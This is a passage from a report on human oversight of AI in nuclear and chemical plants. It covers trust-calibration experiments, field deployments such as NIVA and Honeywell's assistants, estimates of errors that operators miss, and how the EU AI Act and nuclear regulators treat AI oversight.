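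A plant needs the prediction while someone can still act on it, but several of these measures aren't complete until the scenario ends. In the third scenario, the response time runs until the reactor's temperature spikes, so including it in a model would nearly amount to including the outcome. Testing how well the first three or five minutes predict the rest would be more useful.

The logs also contain no examples of people following wrong advice. In this experiment, people who acted sooner generally recovered sooner. A model trained on these logs would probably give a good score to an operator who promptly followed a wrong recommendation, because that operator would look just like a successful participant.

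### Language models and a simulated operator

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Old Dominion University have reviewed the factors that drive trust in large language models for nuclear operators. Knowing these factors helps calibration only if they also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fluent wording, for example, could easily raise trust in right and wrong answers alike.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that limits the AI's guidance according to how likely the operator is to make a mistake. When something goes wrong in the reactor, a machine-learning program diagnoses the event from 33 plant readings. Another program finds the emergency procedure and links each step to the right control on the screen. Restricting the AI to written steps and real controls is meant to stop it from inventing actions.

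The software then runs a simulated operator through the steps. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, attention and reasoning, to predict how long a person would take and where they might become confused. A language model separately estimates the probability of human error with IDHEAS-ECA, the newer NRC method mentioned earlier. A "safety gate" combines the two results. If the risk is above a set threshold, the software must give the operator a suggestion, with information about the risk, and wait for approval before acting.

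Xiao and colleagues tested the framework on a simulator of the HTR-PM, a gas-cooled demonstration reactor. They report that it anticipated where the screens would overload an operator, restricted unsafe recommendations and offered guidance that took the risk into account. This is evidence that the parts can work together in a realistic setting, but it does not show whether the calculated error probabilities match the mistakes that real crews make, or whether crews make fewer mistakes with the software. To find out, researchers would have to compare crews working with and without it, including on faults that it misdiagnoses.

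One weakness of the design would remain even if a demonstration succeeded. The gate requires human approval when the calculated risk of human error is high, so it relies on the operator's judgement when that judgement is expected to be poor. Requiring approval may still be better than letting the software act alone, but it is weak protection unless the operator also gets more time or help.

The other weakness is the automatic diagnosis, which Xiao and colleagues argue eliminates the errors people make when they diagnose faults by hand. If the program names the wrong event, every later step concerns the wrong procedure. The simulated operator would then show how easily a person could carry out that procedure, and it might pass the gate because it was easy.

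### Do explanations expose a wrong answer?

People often propose explanations as the remedy for misplaced trust. In the CISC experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand also had higher awareness scores. But this is only a correlation among 25 people who received good advice, and those who understood the plant better may also have found the AI's suggestions clearer.

A medical trial provides a more direct test because its researchers deliberately made the AI wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased AI's predictions, and still fell by 9.1 points when those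 predictions came with explanations highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

So these explanations did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from bad advice. The result may not carry over exactly to a control room. A highlighted patch on an X-ray is hard to interpret, whereas an operator might easily check an explanation such as "the valve is open but the flow is low" against the instruments. Clinicians working through written cases also cannot take another measurement. But the trial is a strong reason not to assume that explanations work, and Halden's displays of an automated agent's actions also had no measurable benefit for its crews.

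A prediction may be more useful to an overseer than a reason. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that shows what should happen if the operator follows the advice. Suppose the AI predicts that opening a valve will restore the pressure within four minutes. If the pressure is still falling after five, the operator has independent evidence against the AI's diagnosis, provided the pressure gauge is working. The operator has to act on the advice before testing it this way, so the method suits actions that are easy to reverse.

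### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI could also display its uncertainty, so that operators know which advice to check. The benefit could be large. In the earlier invented example, an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 20 are wrong. Suppose it marks 100 recommendations as uncertain, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. If operators check only the marked recommendations and catch 80% of the errors among them, they stop 12 errors and miss 8. If they instead checked 900 recommendations at random with the same catch rate, they would stop 14.4 errors on average and miss 5.6, but they would do nine times as much checking.

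How well this works depends on whether the AI is uncertain about the recommendations it gets wrong. If only 5 of the 20 errors were among the marked recommendations, the same operators would catch 4 and miss 16. They would also have good reason to trust the other 900 recommendations, since the AI had presented them as reliable. Unmarked errors are most likely in conditions new to the AI, where it may not detect that anything is unusual.

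People can also mistake a range on a screen for a statement of uncertainty. Abbas and colleagues describe the influence diagram's band as a confidence interval, but its width comes from how the engineers divided up the scale. A flow of "4 to 7" therefore does not mean that the software has a 95% chance of being right. The exact figure can suggest too much certainty, since a number such as 5.6 is no more likely to be right than the diagnosis behind it. Participants who said that the exact figure increased their trust also tended to trust the AI more in general.

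### Judging before seeing the advice

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators first assess the situation themselves and then choose whether to see the AI's suggestion. They based this recommendation on their observations and did not test it.

Thinking independently first takes time, and saving time was the clearest benefit of the AI in these experiments. In the first scenario, people with the AI acted 169 seconds sooner. Spending two minutes on their own diagnosis first would have removed most of that advantage. The delay might be worthwhile in a plant where operators have half an hour to respond, but not where they have five minutes.

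Amazu and colleagues propose that operators use the advice only when they feel unable to solve the problem alone. That would keep their skills up, but an operator who is stuck is in a poor position to judge whether the AI is right. For oversight, it would be better for operators to record a diagnosis whenever the proposed action could do serious harm, whether or not they feel they need help.

### Warnings and deliberate mistakes

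CRiDiT (2026) takes another approach, warning people when their trust and the system's reliability diverge. This addresses calibration directly, and it could catch a gradual decline in checking that operators may not notice in themselves. But the software has to determine both how reliable the AI currently is and how much the operator trusts it. If it could detect that the AI had become unreliable, it could alert the operator to that or withhold the advice. The estimate of trust would mainly help avoid needless warnings, which matters because operators in an alarm flood will not welcome another warning.

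Bye's "wild idea" of randomly mixing bad advice with good is more drastic. It has some support, because the Berlin students who had encountered a wrong diagnosis were more careful afterwards. It would also give a company the known errors it needs to measure how well its operators catch mistakes.

The risk is that somebody follows the bad advice. Suppose a company made one in ten of its 1,000 recommendations a year deliberately wrong. The careful operators in the earlier example, who caught 72% of errors, would miss 28 of the 100 planted errors, five times the 5.6 real errors they miss now. The company would have created more danger than it removed, unless it could stop every planted action before it reached the plant. Software could do that if the operator only pressed "approve", but it could not stop someone from turning a valve by hand.

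Operators would also come to expect the AI to be wrong more than 10% of the time, when its real error rate is 2%. As Bainbridge objected, they might then ignore it when it was right. The company would surely have to stop planting errors during a real upset, so operators could conclude that advice in an emergency was never deliberately wrong and trust it too much.

Planting the errors in simulator training instead would remove the physical danger. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they will probably be more alert there than on an uneventful night shift, when Bye's idea would be most useful.

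## AI already at work in plants: pilots, reports and interviews

Only a working plant has the long, uneventful shifts on which operators might stop checking the AI's output, so reports from the field could show what simulator studies miss. By late 2026 plants had plenty of AI in use. In US nuclear plants most of it searches documents. At some refineries it warns operators of trouble, and in at least two chemical plants it has adjusted the controls itself. Nearly all the published accounts come from companies that sell or have bought the software and therefore have an interest in its success.

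### A search assistant for the nuclear fleet

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, a Californian startup, released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to US nuclear plants. Three industry bodies helped to develop it: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which promotes safety among the operating companies; the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the three bodies chose the company through a competitive process (*The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, 2026). *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to the US regulator's AI symposium in March 2026, lists INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager. Five power companies sit on the oversight committee with the three bodies.

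NIVA began with two tools, which World Nuclear News describes in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, INPO standards, EPRI reports and similar documents. The Operating Experience Assistant finds reports of past events by meaning as well as keyword. An engineer investigating a vibrating pump might find a useful report from another plant whose staff had described the problem in different words. Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission data.

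The number of plants using NIVA is hard to establish. It is open to every commercial plant that belongs to the industry bodies, but the launch coverage names only one early user, Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors at 12 plants. An IEEE Spectrum article, quoted at length in EditorDavid's Slashdot post *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. Those figures cover AI products in general, including those of Nuclearn, a rival startup, so they aren't a count of NIVA's users. A plant can also accept a tool that its staff seldom open. Even a sponsored article in the trade press, Martin and Tylecote's *AI in nuclear operations* (2026), describes nuclear utilities' results with AI as mixed.

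The main check on NIVA is that it cites its sources. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that every answer includes references to the original records, which users can open. The magazine mentions no rule requiring them to do so. Citations are an improvement on answers with no visible source, because an engineer can see within a minute or two whether the cited passage supports the AI's answer.

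Citations help much less with what the AI leaves out. Suppose twelve past events bear on an engineer's question and the assistant finds ten. All ten citations lead to real, relevant reports, so an engineer who opens every one will find nothing wrong and still miss the other two. To catch this omission error, the engineer would have to search some other way or ask a specialist, which uses up the time the tool saved.

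An old keyword search might have found only six of the twelve, so the engineer may still be better off with NIVA. But engineers who knew the old search was poor had a reason to keep looking, and they may lose that reason when NIVA returns ten good results in a few seconds.

Atomic Canyon tried the two assistants across the industry for six months before the launch. The launch coverage gives no figures on wrong answers or missed documents, though a pilot of that length could have produced them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that earlier work at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without "dangerous errors", but it does not give the number of answers tested. In September 2025 the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* described a lack of standard tests for the quality and reliability of nuclear AI,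 and reported that Atomic Canyon would develop a set with Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's involvement lends the work credibility, but a company that helps write the tests for its own product has a conflict of interest, so outsiders should add questions that the company has not seen.

### How close it comes to the control room

According to the Spectrum article, the NIVA and Nuclearn language models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That was a fair description of the two assistants available in October 2026, but a third will come closer to operations. Austin's presentation describes a troubleshooting tool, led by EPRI, that helps draw up plans for degraded components or system conditions. The March schedule gave its arrival as the second quarter of 2026, but by August Atomic Canyon was aiming only to start a pilot later in the year. Nuclear Engineering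 International expects the tool to suggest possible points of failure and to guide plant operators through technical questions step by step, again with citations.

If an operator consults such a tool during an upset, the tool has entered the control loop in Bye's sense, even though it cannot move a valve. A company could avoid letting this happen without planning to by deciding in advance who may use the tool, for which tasks and in which plant conditions.

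Some AI already deals with the reactor itself. Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with the firm Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts thermal limits, the caps on how much heat the fuel may produce, in boiling water reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave them an innovation award for it in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025). The award does not show how accurate the forecasts are. Trust is easier to calibrate for forecasting than for document search, because engineers can compare each forecast with what the plant's monitoring system later shows, whereas someone who misses a relevant document may never find out.

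### When the checker has plenty of time

Lack of time was the main obstacle to checking at Toledo and in the experiments on AI advice, but people who check documents and analyses may have weeks. Stein argues that the extra time removes some of the danger but creates other dangers that build up too slowly for the people involved to notice. He is writing about staff who use AI to review risk analyses and licensing documents, but much of his argument applies to a plant engineer using NIVA.

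One danger is that, over months or years of good results, reviewers get used to the AI and begin to assume that when it flags nothing, there is nothing to find. The length of the documents makes this worse. Nuclear safety submissions are often too long for anyone to absorb in full, so people want an AI to check them for completeness and are tempted to accept its answer.

Another is loss of skill. If the AI does the routine checks, staff get less practice in the skills they need to spot its mistakes. Bainbridge's operator discovers the loss when he or she has to take over by hand, but a review department may never discover it, because it can keep approving documents at the usual rate, or faster, even when its staff can no longer tell good ones from bad.

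The third is that responsibility is shared so widely that nobody feels it. Several people usually review a nuclear safety document, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the AI's part. To illustrate with invented figures, if three reviewers work independently and each catches 70% of errors, only 2.7% get past all three. If each relies on the other two and catches only 30%, 34% get through, nearly thirteen times as many. If all three read only the same AI summary instead of the document, an error that the summary leaves out will probably get past all of them.

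Stein accepts that slow review has strengths. Later reviewers can catch what earlier ones missed, and having to justify a decision in writing makes people engage with the evidence. But a reviewer can now have the AI write the justification too, and the file would then contain all the expected reasoning even if no person had done any of it.

Stein acknowledges that he has little direct evidence, because AI-assisted regulatory review is new and nobody has used it on a large scale. He relies instead on medicine, aviation and a military case. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot air defence system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system wrongly classified them as threats, and three people died. According to an analysis Stein cites, much of the blame lay with unwarranted trust in the classification and with training that had not taught crews enough about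 verifying it independently. The crews were trained professionals with formal authority over the weapon, so the case is good evidence that an organisation's training and culture can make human oversight nominal. Because they had very little time to decide, however, it is poor evidence about slow review.

His three dangers are therefore predictions, some better supported than others. The experiment in which teams did no better than individuals supports his prediction about responsibility. His prediction that reviewers become steadily less careful over several years is plausible, but it extrapolates from sessions that lasted hours.

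For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein wants a qualified person to form a view before seeing the AI's. An extra day matters little in a three-month review, so the previous section's objection that independent thought uses up the minutes AI advice saves hardly applies here. Stein also recommends doing some reviews without AI to maintain skills, and making a named person responsible for each judgement.

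He would also insert deliberate errors and record how many the reviewers find. This is much safer with documents than in a control room, because the company can remove an inserted error before anyone acts on the document. To have an 80% chance of noticing that reviewers' detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, a company would need about 82 inserted errors in each of the periods it compared. At one error a month, a single plant would need nearly seven years for each period. Twelve plants working at the same rate and pooling their results would need seven months, and an industry that shares one assistant is well placed to organise that.

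### Ten minutes' warning

AI has gone further into the control room in refineries and chemical works. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, sells an Operations Assistant that summarises the state of the plant and guides the operator's response. Honeywell's Russ Ford (2026, in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*) says the assistant predicted possible alarm incidents up to ten minutes ahead at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. In a June press release, Honeywell (2026) put the average warning across several pilots at 5 to 10 minutes.

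Ten extra minutes could be very valuable. In the risk analysis example, the operator had 20 minutes to respond and needed 18. Ten more would raise the margin from 2 minutes to 12, which is enough time to check an independent instrument before acting.

However, a company can calculate the average warning time only from alarms that did sound. To decide how far to trust the predictions, operators also need to know how many were false and how many alarms the AI failed to predict, and Honeywell gives neither figure. A prediction is also harder to check than an alarm. When an alarm sounds, the level has already passed a set limit, which the operator can see. Ten minutes earlier, the instruments may look normal whether the AI is right or wrong.

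The assistant also takes on part of the diagnosis. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* describes a demonstration in which it went beyond the usual alerts and assessed what was happening and how serious it was. An operator who accepts that assessment and then approves an action based on it has checked one AI output against another.

### The agent at Ruwais

Borouge, a petrochemicals company, has worked with Honeywell on autonomous operations at its complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. After trials in 2025, it announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in live production. Ford writes that an AI agent there identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself "with minimal operator oversight", and describes this as closed-loop operation.

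*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), which carries Borouge's announcement, reports results that "indicate the potential" for 20% less downtime, up to 20% more efficiency and operating costs up to 15% lower. These figures are forecasts, and the last two are upper limits. Borouge adds that the technology improves process safety, but gives no measurement.

The details missing from both companies' announcements matter more for judging human oversight. Neither announcement gives the length of the trial, how many abnormal situations occurred or how often an operator stepped in. They also leave out which valves and settings the agent could change, how far it could move them and what happened if it failed or lost a sensor. Ford argues that companies need explicit rules for what AI may recommend, what it may carry out and when people or existing automation take precedence.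 This is good advice, and it would be more convincing if Honeywell published the rules it used at Ruwais.

"Minimal operator oversight" could mean that operators watched every action closely and seldom needed to intervene, which would be some evidence of the agent's reliability. It could also mean that they were busy elsewhere and might have missed a mistake that did not disrupt the process. Successes are hard to count too, because when the agent acts before an alarm sounds, nobody can be certain that the alarm would have sounded, or that an operator would not have dealt with it just as well.

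Honeywell's plans for Experion Cognition would also change who does the overseeing. The company says the product can widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced operators run plants with a veteran's knowledge. Honeywell has a reasonable case, since veterans are retiring and somebody has to run these plants. But if the agent fails, the person who takes over will have less experience and more equipment to look after than today's operator. Bainbridge described a similar problem. A company that hires on this basis needs another safeguard for when the agent's knowledge is wrong or unavailable.

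As of the June release, Borouge still planned further demonstrations before deciding how widely to use the technology. Ruwais was therefore a pilot, and it is too early to treat it as proof that AI can run a petrochemical plant unsupervised.

### The distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, announced in March 2022 that its reinforcement learning software had controlled the distillation column mentioned at the start of this report, at a JSR chemical plant, for 35 days without a break. Operators had been adjusting the valves by hand because conventional automatic control wasn't good enough for the job. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR, adopted the software for regular use in 2023, after roughly a year of operation. The companies reported that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control.

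This was a narrower job than the one at Ruwais. The software controlled one column, and if it had failed in its first year, the operators on shift would have known how to run the column because they had done so themselves the year before. That fallback will weaken over the years unless ENEOS Materials arranges regular practice.

Thirty-five days, though long for an experiment, is very short for a safety record. Even if the AI caused no dangerous deviation in that time, the true rate could still be as high as 31 a year, at 95% confidence, assuming deviations occur at a constant average rate. A full year without one would lower that limit to three a year. Supporting the figure of 0.1 a year used in the risk analysis section would take 30 years without a dangerous deviation, and an important update during that time would raise the question of whether the earlier years still counted. Ten similar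 columns running the same software could provide the evidence in three years if their owners shared their records.

A developer can show fairly quickly that an AI saves steam, because every hour of operation provides evidence. But evidence about rare, dangerous errors takes decades to collect unless it comes from deliberate testing.

| AI | What it does | What people do | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
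| NIVA, US nuclear plants | Finds documents and answers questions about them | Read the answer, may open the citations, decide | Six-month pilot, but no error rate |
| Operations Assistant, Port Arthur | Predicts alarms and suggests responses | Decide and act | Up to 10 minutes' warning, but no count of false predictions |
| Agent at Ruwais | Corrects abnormal situations itself | Supervise, with "minimal" involvement | Potential savings, but no count of interventions |
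| Yokogawa's controller, Japan | Runs one distillation column | Supervise | 35 days, then regular use; about 40% less steam |

### How often operators refuse

The announcements about NIVA and Ruwais quote founders, executives and managers, but no control-room operator describing a shift with the AI. The companies also do not publish logs of how often operators followed the AI, overrode it or turned it off, although a modern control system could record most of this automatically.

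Older automation gives some idea of what such logs might contain. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* (2002), by Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, covered about 26,000 ordinary controllers in the process industries, which hold variables such as level or temperature at a target. It classed 36% as open loop, meaning that for much of the time the controller was in manual or could not influence the process because its valve had reached a limit. Honeywell sold a service for finding such problems, so it had a reason to publicise them, but the sample is far larger than in any experiment described so far.

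Operators may have had good reason to switch off some of the 36%, since Desborough and Miller rated only about a third of all the controllers as excellent or acceptable. An operator who switches off a controller that makes a valve swing back and forth has judged it correctly. In other cases the controller may be fine but the valve sticks, or somebody put the controller in manual for a repair two years ago and nobody has switched it back. The figure does not separate these cases from those where operators reject a good controller, and a company would need to separate them before deciding whether to retrain its operators or repair its equipment.

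Operators can also refuse automation without switching it off. Advanced control software usually works within upper and lower limits that the operator sets. An operator can bring these limits so close together that the software has almost nothing to adjust, while the log still shows it as running. Advisory AI is even simpler to refuse, since the operator can ignore it, and a count of how often people press "reject" would miss both kinds of refusal.

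Overriding automation can save lives. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused the software described in the section on transparency to keep pushing the nose down. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that the software was using and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. Their maintenance log entry did not mention this. A few hours later, a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing what the first crew had learned about the problem and how to stop it. They met the same fault but did not find the solution, and all 189 people on board died.

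The crew at Three Mile Island also overrode automation, wrongly, when they cut back emergency cooling that had started by itself. In a log that recorded only overrides, they would look the same as the Lion Air crew. For the record to be useful, operators have to note why they overrode the automation, and someone has to establish later whether they were right.

That would take little work. When an operator rejects advice or takes control from an AI, the system could ask for a one-line reason once the plant is stable, and an engineer could compare it with the plant data the following week. Over a year the company would learn where its AI is weak. Managers would have to avoid treating a low override rate as a target, because operators who know they will have to defend each refusal will probably refuse less often, even when refusing is the right decision.

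### Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

Field records show well whether people use a system, what they complain about and how they work around it, but they are a poor measure of how many wrong recommendations people accepted. An error that nobody noticed and the plant tolerated looks like a success in the log.

A company can find some of these errors by auditing advice that its operators accepted. An engineer who has plenty of time and knows what the plant did next checks whether each recommendation in a random sample was right. The sample has to be fairly large. If operators accepted 1,000 recommendations and an audit of 100 found no errors, the 1,000 could still include as many as 28 errors, at 95% confidence.

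Two independent checks give another estimate, by a method that biologists use to count animals they can't all catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a year's advice, another finds 15, and 10 of them are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so that reviewer probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total at 30:

**estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

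Together the two found 25 different errors, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Two reviewers who rely on the same faulty gauge, or who both read the AI's explanation first, will tend to find and miss the same errors. Their agreement will then make the AI look safer than it is.

Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are putting AI into nuclear simulators for training and analysis. If trainers planted wrong advice there, as suggested earlier, plants could compare how many errors their crews catch in the simulator with how often the same crews check the AI on shift. A crew that catches 80% of errors in training but opens the independent trend for only one recommendation in ten at work is probably missing most of the AI's errors on shift.

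## What regulators require and what proof of oversight they accept

European Union law on AI mostly requires companies to put oversight arrangements in place, such as a named overseer and a stop button. A company can do this without knowing how many of the AI's errors the overseer would catch. Nuclear regulators have more experience of asking for evidence that crews can do their jobs, but they have not yet settled how to apply this approach to AI.

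### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and Article 14 covers human oversight of them. Suppliers must provide measures that enable the overseer to do five things, and the company using the AI must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises clause (a) as requiring that overseers be able to understand the AI's capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working. The invented AI was right 98% of the time in steady running and 60% during startup. Its operators would need to know both figures, so somebody would first have to measure them. The announcements in the previous section contain no error rates.

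The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording of the other four clauses. Under clause (b), overseers should "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the AI, particularly when it gives advice. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since warning the Berlin students protected them far less than letting them see the aid fail. A supplier might satisfy clause (b) with a paragraph in the manual, but letting overseers see a planted error during their own training would probably improve safety more.

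Clause (c) requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. This can be difficult because they may mistake a range of recommended settings, like the one in the formaldehyde experiment, for a statement of confidence.

Clause (d) covers the ability to disregard, override or reverse the AI's output, and clause (e) covers the ability to stop the AI in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. But the plant keeps running when the AI stops. If an AI that controls a vessel's outlet valve halts and leaves the valve in its last position, the level will drift as soon as the inflow changes. A safe state therefore has to include whatever controls the valve next, such as a conventional controller or an automatic shutdown. Some actions, such as venting gas, also can't be reversed.

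Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no time limit for them to act. Technical standards could supply such figures, and a company that followed the official European ones would be presumed to comply with the law. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on suppliers' quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication.

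### Which plant systems count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk under the EU AI Act if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component of one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both conditions.

The listed uses include safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical works and oil refineries are not on the list. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, so the list could cover it, but none of the draft's examples deals with controlling a power station. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft also treats a use as high-risk only if the company using the AI is a designated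 "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one power company and not at another.

The act can still apply to a chemical works through its equipment. The regulated products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in such plants, but the product must also require certification by an outside body. An AI that cuts the feed to keep a vessel from bursting might be covered, while one that only improves the vessel's yield probably would not be.

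In July 2026 the EU amended the act and redefined "safety component". The new definition, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance, optimisation or convenience when these are unrelated to safety. But any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component.

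The exception matters because the supplier determines the AI's intended purpose, as a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. A supplier could describe an alarm filter as user assistance, but people could die if the filter hid an alarm the operator needed. That risk ought to make the filter a safety component, however the supplier describes it.

The amendments also exempted machinery from the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules. For other products, the Commission may limit certain AI Act duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives at least equal protection.

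| AI in a plant | Likely treatment under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in gas, heating, water or electricity supply, at a designated critical entity | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside certification | High-risk, though product law may replace some duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of machinery that needs outside certification | Machinery rules instead of Article 14 | Depends on the new requirements |
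| Optimiser at a chemical works whose failure would endanger nobody | Not high-risk | Does not apply |

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them, partly because the standards were late. According to McCann FitzGerald's briefing, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private power company could therefore install an AI in November 2027 and use it for many years without meeting Article 14. It might lose that exemption if retraining the AI on new plant data counts as a significant design change.

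### When the operator becomes a reason for exemption

The draft guidelines treat many advisory systems leniently. One example in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* is an AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage. The Commission does not consider it high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options and is one precaution among several. The Commission also argues that a false warning would not cause an outage.

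That covers false warnings but not missing ones. Operators who depend on the warnings may stop looking for signs of trouble themselves and miss a fault that the AI does not flag. Most of the Berlin students who had only received a warning missed such a fault.

The reasoning is also circular. The Commission relies on the operator's judgement as a reason not to class the AI as high-risk, so Article 14 does not require anyone to ensure that the operator can exercise that judgement. By the same logic, an assistant that predicted alarms at a European gas plant might escape the requirement because a person reads its predictions.

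The examples do not draw a clear line either. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them so that an operator can check them. A tool that diagnoses alarms in a plant could fit either description.

The examples may change, since the Commission published the draft in May 2026, before legislators adopted the new definition of a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

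Companies whose AI is not high-risk have a much lighter duty towards the staff who use it. They must take measures to support employees' "AI literacy", but since the 2026 amendments they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Chemical works must comply with ordinary safety law, whatever software they use. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and Norway's offshore safety regulator both enforce law that largely sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. In Britain, a company must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under such law, a company that counts on operators to catch an AI's mistakes must be able to justify relying on them. HSE already objects when operators depend on the control system's own sensor and display, and that objection would apply even without a rule about AI.

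### Three nuclear regulators and the time to check

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They sort uses of AI by how much the AI does without people and how serious its failure would be.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, with little or no human intervention |
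|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1: more freedom to deploy | Region 2: less time for people to intervene |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3: people can verify the output before using it | Region 4: people may be unable to verify the output in time |

An AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems would fall in region 3. The regulators want a robust verification process for it, because an undetected error could do serious harm, perhaps at several reactors that use the same AI. Region 4 might include AI-optimised control and protection, where either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

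The regulators accept that a person might be able to verify a region 4 output, but not within a reasonable time. Adding an "approve" button would therefore not move an AI out of region 4. The same AI could move from region 3 to region 4 during an upset. An operator with few alarms may be able to verify a diagnosis in five minutes, while one facing an alarm every few seconds, as at Toledo, may be unable to verify it at all.

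People need time to verify an AI's answer, but having time does not ensure that they will catch its errors. Some of the Berlin students accepted a wrong diagnosis after opening every reading that contradicted it. A company that places its AI in region 3 should have to show that people find the AI's errors when they have time to look.

AI that seems unimportant can also create risk indirectly. The regulators describe an AI that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. If the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor also has to shut down more often, which places more demands on its protection system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protection system faces one demand a year and fails once in 100,000 demands. If the AI's advice doubled the number of demands, then even with the protection system unchanged, the expected rate of failed shutdowns would double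 from one to two per 100,000 years.

The regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance for most AI systems, and warn that earlier results can become obsolete if the AI changes in service. Nobody can therefore give a dependable value for *p* in the formula for uncaught errors, so the total would remain unknown even if a plant carefully measured how well its operators catch errors.

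They recommend getting assurance from the equipment around the AI. If conventional devices limit the AI's outputs to a range that is safe in all conditions, the plant does not have to depend on the AI's judgement or on somebody noticing a mistake. They also recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI.

Some plants will still rely on people, and the regulators distinguish AI from the instruments that operators use now. Reactor operators learn to trust their panels because the instruments are reliable and predictable, and because a fault in one usually shows up on another. Operators can even memorise the logic circuits, which they cannot do with an AI whose workings are hidden. They may therefore second-guess everything the AI does or stop checking it.

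The regulators therefore want designers to consider how people will recognise that they need to intervene, how control will pass to them, and when it may return to the AI. The last is easy to neglect. An operator who takes over because the AI has misread a sensor should not return control just because the level has settled, since the sensor may still be wrong.

The regulators state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and if one of them accepts a use of AI, the other two do not have to. The recommendations in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, are also not binding. They represent experts' opinions, not a consensus of the agency's member states. The report covers topics from data management to the business case for AI, and its section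 on human factors takes up less than two of more than fifty pages.

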